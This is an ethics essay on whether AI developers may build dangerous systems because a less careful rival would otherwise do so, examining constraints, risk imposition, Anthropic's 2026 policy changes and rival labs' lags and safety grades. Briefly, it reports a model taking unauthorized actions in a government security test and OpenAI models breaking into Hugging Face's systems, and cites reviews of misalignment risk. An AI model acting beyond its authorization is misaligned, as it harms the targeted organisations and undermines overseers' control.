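# "If We Don't Build It, Someone Less Careful Will": Judging the Replacement Defense of Dangerous AI Development

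## The defense and the moral terms needed to judge it

A few companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call these systems, and the work of surpassing them, the frontier. Some of the people who run or work at these companies think such systems could one day kill everyone or take control of the world from humans, but they build them anyway. They argue that if they abstained, either by never starting or by stopping, a less careful company or a rival state would build the dangerous system instead, and everyone would be in more danger. The replacement defense is the claim that building dangerous AI is permissible for this reason.

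Only a developer who accepts that the product is dangerous needs this defense. An engineer who thinks her system is harmless can explain why, regardless of what her competitors might do. Someone who thinks the danger is worth risking whatever others do doesn't need the defense either. The blogger Nicholas Decker takes this second view of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone now alive will otherwise die, and that because this technology is the only plausible way to prevent that, it is worth developing even at a substantial risk of extinction. Decker's argument, if it works at all, would work even for the only developer on Earth, whereas the replacement defense requires a rival. So a developer who relies on the replacement defense alone has conceded that the system might kill people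 and that, without the rival, the developer would have no justification to offer them.

In a simple example, Firm A and Firm B can each build the same kind of AI system, which might kill everyone. Firm A tests at length, spends heavily on safety research and would delay a launch over a bad result. Firm B is less careful in all these ways. Firm A's leaders believe that if they abstain, Firm B will build the system, and that everyone will then be more likely to die than if Firm A had built it. Nobody outside the two firms has agreed to either risk. The size of the two risks matters a great deal, and so does the assumption that by building the system, Firm A would keep Firm B from doing so, but the moral questions can be identified before anyone estimates the risks.

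### Constraints

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results, and that it makes no basic difference who brings those results about. If Firm A's leaders are right that the world is safer when they build than when they abstain, then on this view they should build, and on stricter versions of it, abstaining would be wrong.

Deontologists deny that outcomes alone determine what is right. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a standard case called Transplant. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply all of them. Killing the sixth would leave four more people alive, but almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. Doing so would violate a constraint, a moral limit on what one may do to people that holds even when crossing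 it would improve the outcome. In McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011), constraints are defined as not stemming from special relationships, unlike a parent's duties to a child, so people owe them even to strangers. Firm A is therefore bound by them even though it has never met most of the people it would endanger and has promised them nothing.

On the most familiar deontological views, as Alexander and Moore explain, constraints forbid a person to commit a wrong even to reduce the number of wrongs of the same kind. The surgeon may not kill his healthy patient to stop two other surgeons from killing theirs. Critics find this paradoxical, since if such killings are bad, fewer of them must be better. The usual reply is that these duties are personal, so each surgeon has a duty not to kill but not a duty to keep the total down by killing. This reply is especially important for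 Firm A, which proposes to do a dangerous thing so that Firm B will not do a more dangerous one.

Deontologists also disagree about how firm constraints are. Absolutists think they hold whatever the consequences, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists think a constraint gives way once the consequences of respecting it become dire enough, so torturing an innocent person might be forbidden to save two lives but permitted to save a thousand. Kant's saying is usually hyperbole, but in Firm A's case the world might actually perish. On the threshold view, unlike the absolutist one, the firm's leaders could argue that these stakes justify overriding a constraint.

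A more basic question is whether any constraint applies to Firm A's leaders. The surgeon in Transplant intends to kill a particular man, whereas Firm A's leaders do not intend anyone's death and may never cause one. Some deontologists accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that the strictest prohibitions cover only harm that people intend, as an end or as a means, and that good enough results can justify merely risking or foreseeing harm. Others think the central wrong is using people as a means without their consent, and Firm A does not use the people it endangers, any more than a driver uses the pedestrians he might hit. On either view, the ban on killing in Transplant does not automatically apply to Firm A, and if Firm A violates a constraint, it must be one against exposing people to risk.

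### Risk without harm

Such a constraint is hard to deny in some cases. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) describes someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the man never learns what happened. He has suffered no injury or fear, yet the shooter has plainly wronged him. Smith finds the usual signs of an infringed right: no amount of fun for the shooter or anyone else could justify the act, a bystander could legitimately have used force to prevent it, and punishment afterwards would be legitimate. Risk imposition, or exposing people to a chance of harm without their agreement, can therefore wrong them even if no harm follows. Likewise, even if Firm A's system turns out to be perfectly safe, the firm may still have wronged everyone who lived through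 the launch.

The standard difficulty with a right against having risks imposed on us is that people constantly impose risks on one another. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of driving. Anyone who drives through a town makes it very slightly more likely that somebody there will die, and a strict right against every such increase would make social life impossible. Smith's example is a man making toast, who runs a risk of perhaps one in billions of starting a fire that kills his neighbor. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), considers the difficulty nearly fatal to the idea of such a right unless somebody can say how much risk is too much. Decker uses it to accuse deontologists of hypocrisy, arguing that since they drive to work, they cannot object to AI merely because it risks people's lives, and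 that once they start arguing about which risks are too high, they have adopted consequentialism.

One repair is to set a threshold below which imposing a risk infringes nobody's rights. Smith raises two problems for it. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the shooter picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chambered guns, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the act still seems outrageous. The second problem concerns risks spread over many people. Suppose a man can dump poison in a pond he shares with one neighbor, exposing the neighbor to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. He can instead dump it in a river, exposing each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two figures would allow dumping in the river but not in the pond, even though dumping in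 the river has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, would not use a threshold. He holds that imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, but that the infringement is permissible when the reasons for it are strong enough. For example, a man who suddenly falls ill may take a drug from someone else's stockpile if he will die without it and has no time to ask. This view seems correct about the drug but is less convincing about the small risk from making toast, because a right does not seem to be worth much if someone's wish for a warm breakfast is enough to justify infringing it.

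Neither repair is finished, but the unsolved cases all concern very small risks or trivial benefits, and Firm A's case involves neither. A developer who uses the replacement defense has already granted that the risk is big enough to need defending. The river case does not help Firm A either. If a system will kill either everyone or no one, each person alive bears the full chance of catastrophe, however many people share it. Nor would it help Firm A's leaders much to say that they intend no harm. Smith imagines a shooter who has no wish to endanger the sleeper and plays only because a third party has offered him a slice of toast, and this shooter is hardly better than one who plays for the thrill.

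Decker is right that numbers have to play some part. Hansson concedes that any line between reasonable and unreasonable risks will probably have to draw on probabilities and benefits, which deontological theories do not themselves supply. But we can use numbers without basing the decision on their total. Someone can know the odds in the game with 100,000 revolvers and still forbid it, however many spectators enjoy it, because they refuse to weigh that enjoyment against the sleeper's life.

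Hansson also partly explains why driving is acceptable. Each driver may endanger the others a little because the others may do the same, and this exchange of risks is fair if it belongs to a system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage. It is doubtful that frontier AI fits this description. Almost nobody who bears the risk from Firm A could impose a similar risk in return, and it is unclear whether the benefits would reach them on fair terms. Firm A's leaders therefore need a different justification from the driver's, and they offer the replacement defense.

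### George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973) described almost the same predicament in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He is in poor health and has small children, and the strain of supporting the family falls on his wife. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George declines because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue its work anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist approached George partly because this other candidate alarms him.

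Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results in happiness or welfare, and Williams thinks they must tell George to take the job. He thinks they must also find this answer obvious, which bothers him as much as the answer itself. They are committed to what Williams calls negative responsibility, the view that a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he brings about himself. This view excludes the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". It also lets the other candidate's enthusiasm for weapons determine what George, who hates them, must do all day. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity and concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

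That verdict is a limited guide to Firm A's case. Williams bases his argument on George's own deepest commitments and hardly mentions the people whom the weapons might kill. An engineer at Firm A who has spent her working life making AI safe could sincerely say that integrity is her reason for taking the job. A constraint protects the people at risk, and they have the same complaint whether or not the person endangering them is acting on her own commitments. George would also be one employee in a laboratory that already exists, while Firm A's leaders decide whether theirs will exist. And Williams accepted that the presence of a worse rival can matter, since in a companion case about a man named Jim, he supposed that the utilitarian was probably right.

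The question in George's case also applies to Firm A. If work is wrong, or would be wrong if nobody else were waiting to do it, does a keener rival's readiness to do it change what one may do oneself? Williams warns that such examples tend to leave out alternatives and how the agent got into the situation. Both omissions could make Firm A look better than it should, because its leaders may have options besides building or abstaining, and may have helped start the race they now cite as their reason for taking part.

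### Denying, justifying, excusing

People can offer the replacement defense as a justification or as an excuse. The classic treatment of the difference is J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57). Suppose someone drops a tea tray. If she explains that an emotional storm was about to break out, she is justifying what she did by claiming it was a good thing to do in the circumstances. If she explains that there was a wasp, she is offering an excuse. She accepts that it was a bad thing to do but denies that she was fully responsible. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that philosophers have found it hard to agree on exactly how justifications and excuses differ. Roughly, a justification makes an act permissible, while an excuse leaves the act wrong but gives others a reason to blame the agent less.

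Austin's idea of justification covers two pleas that Firm A's leaders need to keep apart. They might make the no-difference claim, that they wrong no one because people would have faced the same danger anyway. Or they might offer a lesser-evil justification, admitting that they cross a constraint but arguing that this is permitted because it prevents something much worse. The man who takes the drug from the stockpile is in the second position. He permissibly infringes the owner's right, but most people would expect him to pay for what he took. Similarly, if Firm A has only a lesser-evil justification, it may well owe something to the people it puts at risk. If the no-difference claim is sound, the firm has wronged nobody and has nothing to make up for.

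People often don't distinguish these pleas in ordinary speech. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and spoke of his worries about the technology, told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work (quoted in Silk 2023, *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*). Strictly speaking, an excuse would concede that the work was wrong. It would also not help Firm A's leaders, who have yet to decide whether to build, because the prospect of being blamed less afterwards can hardly justify choosing to do wrong.

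The first questions are factual ones about what developers who offer the defense are asserting and whether a less careful firm really would take their place. The no-difference claim comes next, followed by the lesser-evil justification. That justification requires that the evil prevented be large enough compared with the risk imposed (proportionality) and that no less harmful option would prevent it (necessity). It faces an added difficulty here because the evil in question is someone else's wrongdoing. Whatever survives of the defense must then be tested against court rulings on the same plea in other settings, and against the fact that every AI developer can make the plea at the same time. The last question is what developers still owe if they go ahead.

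## Establishing what the developer is claiming

Sam Altman used a version of the replacement defense before OpenAI, the company he now runs, existed. On May 25, 2015, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that evening that the idea was probably worth a conversation. The exchange came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

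Altman did not explain in the email why Google should not be first, but a later message in the same collection gives a reason. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled artificial general intelligence. Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry, but they had also begun to worry about Musk, who was insisting on control of OpenAI. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as racing each other to build superintelligence (AI smarter than humans) while agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity. Musk had started as a partner in keeping the technology from Google, but eight years later he and Altman could each name the other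 as the person who would build it instead.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, based its early public case for working at the frontier mostly on research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would therefore miss much of what they needed to study. Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, and mentioned that it had held back the first version of its model Claude in 2022. This argument differs somewhat from the replacement defense because it does not depend on anyone taking Anthropic's place. It still depends loosely on other developers, since there would be less need to study dangerous systems if nobody was going to build them.

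Askell and Carlsmith make the replacement claim in *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document about the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They call the company's position peculiar because it is developing what it believes might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and they describe this as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

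Joe Carlsmith had put the point more starkly in November 2025, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He thought the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that its benefits did not justify anyone, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence with current knowledge. In his view, the "only viable justifications" for trying appeal to the possibility that someone else will do it instead. A developer who accepts his estimate of the danger therefore needs the replacement defense, but the defense may still fail. Carlsmith said that how to act while nothing restrains the other developers is a complicated question.

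### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not get the safeguards ready in time. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Under the old policy, Anthropic tried to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do their safety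 research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy had taken rivals into account from the start. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, trace how their role grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. In the second version, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In version 3, the behavior of rivals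 became the main reason for the policy's design. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters because, as Anthropic concedes in the policy, it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which of its conditions apply. That uncertainty used to leave the strict safeguards in place, and now it leaves the weaker ones. Anthropic still promises that if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. A sincere user of the replacement defense ought to make this promise, because a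 developer with no competitor close behind can't claim that someone else would take its place.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, also favored the change because the old policy attached such severe consequences to declaring a model dangerous that the company had an incentive not to declare it. He thought pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, some of whom would treat the pause as an opportunity. He still thought a unilateral pause could turn out to be right, on non-consequentialist as well as consequentialist grounds, but he doubted he could specify the circumstances well enough for the company to commit to one in advance.

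Critics had several replies. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, while a published report admitting high risk will not have the same effect. Some people had understood the old commitment as binding and lost trust in the company. Other developers might also copy the weaker promises without the new reporting duties. And if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation than it is.

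Williams and Freund still came to a more favorable view because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments nobody will follow. That seems right, but a company that openly admits it would not pause has not yet shown that continuing is permissible.

Anthropic later softened the change. In an April 2026 revision it said that it might pause in situations its formal commitments did not cover, and in the July version it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company did pause that summer. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a model took unauthorized actions during a government security test. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the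 systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Neither pause was long enough to test the February argument about falling behind, but both show that a developer who says it is pointless to stop alone should be asked how long a stop it has in mind.

Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested it was impossible for any one company to slow development without help from regulators. This could mean that one company cannot slow the whole field, or that one company cannot slow itself. The first claim may well be true, but the summer's pauses showed that the second is false, unless "impossible" just means too damaging to the company.

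### Rival companies and rival states

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his argument more on rival states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that a decision not to build AI would either deny humanity the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, though he also thinks it reckless to build too fast. He proposes that developers slow down, first within democratic countries and then, if possible, in agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

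Only the reason about authoritarian states is a replacement argument. The appeal to benefits, like Decker's argument for taking the risk, would hold even for a developer with no rivals. A developer needs the replacement defense because it concedes that its work is dangerous, but Amodei takes back much of that concession when he claims that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

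Amodei adds, in parentheses, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an odd promise for someone who relies on the replacement defense. If Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, its rivals would presumably still be trying, and by the reasoning of the February policy, it should stay in the race. In its 2023 statement, the company similarly wrote that if AI safety proves unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The promise and the policy could be reconciled if the promise covers the case where safety is unattainable and the policy covers the case where it is attainable but slow. Even so, the promise looks more like respect for a constraint than a calculation about what rivals will do.

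The version about states also isn't enough to justify a particular company's decision to build. In a paper setting out two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. If that is true, some democratic country should have a developer at the frontier, but it doesn't follow that the developer should be Anthropic. If Firm A and Firm B are both American, Firm A could abstain and the United States would still have Firm B. To justify building by the country's need, Firm A also has to use the version about companies and argue that Firm B is too careless to be trusted with the country's lead.

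People usually worry that a rival company will be careless and cause an accident, whereas they mostly worry that an authoritarian state will succeed and use the power to dominate others. The second worry is closer to the one OpenAI's founders had about Hassabis and Musk. Someone weighing the defense then has to compare a risk that everyone dies with a risk of tyranny, and the two may not deserve the same weight.

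The remedies also differ. One government could bind both Firm A and Firm B, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China. In his September plan, Amodei treats competition among American companies as something a government can fix, because he thinks companies in democracies could slow down together without giving up the American lead. Anthropic says in the 2028 paper that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient for frontier systems. A larger lead makes the threat from China a weaker reason not to slow down now.

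### The premises

Put together, these statements yield an argument with five steps:

1. If this developer abstains, someone else will build the dangerous AI.
2. They will build it soon, so abstaining gains little time.
3. They will build it less carefully, or put it to worse use.
4. The total risk is therefore lower if this developer builds than if it abstains.
5. It is therefore permissible for this developer to build.

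Altman asserted the first premise outright in 2015, while Askell and Carlsmith state it only conditionally. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the general idea in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race it complains of. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks society has no choice, since governments might be able to stop every developer even if no single developer can stop the rest. But the premise only concerns what happens if one firm drops out and the laws stay as they are, and Karpf's argument does not settle that.

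The word "soon" in the second premise matters because the benefit of abstaining depends on how long the replacement would take. If the replacement would take ten years to catch up, abstaining would give everyone ten more years to make AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. If he is right, a rival who would arrive eighteen months later is not an immediate replacement, because abstaining would gain valuable time.

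The third premise compares two developers, and the comparison can change. Firm A may be more careful than Firm B today, but if it keeps up by testing less and launching earlier, it will gradually lose the greater care that was supposed to justify its taking part. So the premise has to be true of how Firm A will behave during the race, which may differ from how its founders behaved when they entered it.

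Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth does not follow. Suppose Firm A's system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and Firm B's a 20% chance. If Firm A builds and Firm B therefore doesn't, the risk is half what it would have been. But if both firms build, and the two dangers are independent, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. That is higher than the 20% risk if Firm A had stayed out. Firm A's decision to build therefore lowers the risk only if it keeps Firm B from building or makes Firm B much more careful.

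Altman's email suggests that he wanted to beat a rival, since he wanted someone to get there before Google. Amodei relies instead on influencing rivals. He says that his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic can use this influence to make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He also admits that the influence works best from the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Whether the influence outweighs the acceleration is a factual question, and a chief executive's anecdotes about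 recruitment are weak evidence that it does.

The last step, from the fourth premise to the conclusion, is moral rather than factual. A consequentialist can take it more or less directly once the benefits are also counted. A deontologist also needs to know either why building crosses no constraint or why crossing one is permitted here, just as she needs more than the number of lives saved to conclude that the surgeon in Transplant may kill his patient.

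### Telling the three claims apart

Developers who say "someone else would have built it anyway" may be making the no-difference claim, a lesser-evil justification or an excuse, and they rarely make clear which. Each depends on different facts. If both firms' systems had a 20% chance of killing everyone, Firm A's leaders could say that people face the same danger whoever builds, but they could not claim a lesser evil, because they would be preventing nothing. A lesser-evil justification requires Firm A's system to be less dangerous, such as 10% against the other firm's 20%, and the difference must be large enough to justify what Firm A does to people. An excuse requires some pressure or limitation that makes the wrong easier to understand, and it doesn't depend on either figure.

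Kaplan's remark that stopping wouldn't help anyone sounds most like the no-difference claim. So does "marginal risk analysis", which Anthropic introduced in the February policy and defines as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes the first premise. To Anthropic's credit, the policy also requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If a marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and list what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to hide. But a risk that adds little to the total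 is not necessarily a small risk to impose, and treating it as one still needs a moral argument.

The constitution's claim that it is "better" to have careful developers at the frontier, and Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk, are closer to a lesser-evil justification. They contain its factual half but omit the admission that building crosses a constraint and so needs justifying to the people it endangers. Carlsmith comes closest to admitting this in his own statement, where he objects to any private company having the power to expose everyone alive to such a risk.

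Hinton called his own version an excuse, and parts of the constitution could serve as one. Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that competition, limited time and immature science constrain what Anthropic can do. They then reject the excuse by adding, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." They also apologize to Claude for any unnecessary costs it may be bearing, if it is the kind of being that can be wronged. They do not apologize there to the people who bear the risk.

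A speaker can move between these claims without noticing. Suppose a journalist asks Firm A's chief executive why she is building something so dangerous. She answers that the world is much safer with her firm in front, which is a lesser-evil argument. When asked what she owes the people she is endangering, she says they would have been in danger anyway, so she has taken nothing from them. When the journalist says that her products have made Firm B move faster, she replies that her investors and competitors leave her no choice. Each answer might be defensible alone, but she has gone from a justification to a denial that anyone has a complaint, and then to an excuse. The no-difference claim let her avoid discussing compensation, and the excuse let her avoid having to show that her firm reduces the risk.

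The easiest way to catch this is to ask the developer whether the people at risk have a complaint, and then hold her to the answer. Only the no-difference claim lets her say they have none, and if she offers an excuse, she is committed to stopping if she can. It also helps to ask what discovery would make her quit. If she believes she is choosing the lesser evil, she should quit on learning that her firm raises the total risk, or that a less harmful option would work as well. If no such discovery would change her mind, her reason for building is probably not the rival.

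## Checking whether a less careful developer would take the place

A developer who would quit if she learned that her firm raises the total risk has to find out a lot about its rivals. Much of the evidence dates from 2026, and it supports some premises of the replacement defense much better than others.

### How soon a rival would catch up

For a single American company, the first two premises look strong. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one of the American companies abstained, the other two would continue. They release new models every few months and often overtake one another, so losing one would probably not slow progress at the frontier for long.

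Public comparisons can miss part of a company's lead, because companies keep some models to themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses one such model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. He thinks it was probably the best in the world. It was only about a month's progress ahead on a general index of capability, but on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models. A lead in research ability matters more if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and outsiders can't see it unless the company discloses it.

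Chinese companies would take longer to replace an American leader. On an index of many benchmark scores compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. That summer, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, also lagged behind the American frontier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that American export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could bring the lag to nine months.

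The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the opposite impression, putting the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both accounts could be true, since the last few percentage points on a test can take many months to gain.

The lags are similar for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers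 can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so I trust the private-test figures more.

For some dangers, even the longer lag hardly matters. In October, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If a careful company refuses to sell a capability like this, a criminal may only have to wait half a year to download an open-weight model that has it.

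Loss of control is different, because nobody has built the system that worries Firm A's leaders. A follower who reaches today's frontier in seven months has only matched existing systems.

### Whether the followers need the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. The actual difference is about that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

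The poorer companies could try to invent better methods, but Ho doubts that they invent them faster than the leaders. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most notable inventions, and testing a new idea takes a lot of computing power. Copying an existing method is easier. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) within months of OpenAI's first one.

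Followers can also train their models on the leaders' outputs, a practice loosely called distillation. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that this cuts the computing power they need by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, 2026) that this was not the only explanation for their progress.

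The leaders are therefore partly responsible for how close their rivals are. Anthropic seems to worry about helping its rivals catch up. When the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

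This is only a modest objection when one company is deciding whether to abstain, because if Anthropic stopped, followers could still copy OpenAI and Google. It is a better objection when the defense is about rival states. If every American developer stopped, Chinese companies would have no newer American systems to copy, and to get past today's frontier they would have to make the next discoveries themselves with much less computing power. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that it may be widening. The longer run is less certain because it depends on export controls, smuggled chips and how hard the Chinese government decides to push. China would probably get past today's frontier eventually, but the seven-month lag is a poor guide to how long that would take on its own.

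### Who would be less careful

The third premise is weaker, at least for the companies that now offer the defense. The fullest public comparison of how careful they are is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports failing scores of 0.65 for Elon Musk's xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek.

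If Anthropic abstained, the companies best placed to benefit would be OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are already at the frontier and came second and third for safety. Anthropic scored 0.38 of a grade point higher than OpenAI and about two full points higher than xAI. Someone at Anthropic could reasonably say that the world would be worse off with xAI in front, but xAI is not the most likely replacement. A developer who justifies building by pointing to the worst company in the field is therefore making the wrong comparison.

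The grades are also weak evidence of how likely any developer is to cause a catastrophe. The experts judged policies, testing and governance, and nobody knows how to convert a C+ into a probability. Even the most careful developer can still be far too careless. On existential safety, the ability to control systems far more capable than today's, no company scored above a C−, and panelists called existing efforts "entirely inadequate".

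Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both ranked above xAI, so the index doesn't support a simple contrast between careful American companies and reckless Chinese ones either. The institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership, and neither company has published a full safety framework. Still, the people at risk have little reason to care whether a company is careful by choice or because its government requires it. The worry that an authoritarian state would use AI to dominate others is separate, and a safety ranking cannot resolve it.

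In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, outside reviewers from METR, considered Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

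A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data and also found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic's current record is therefore weak evidence about how safely it would build the system its leaders fear.

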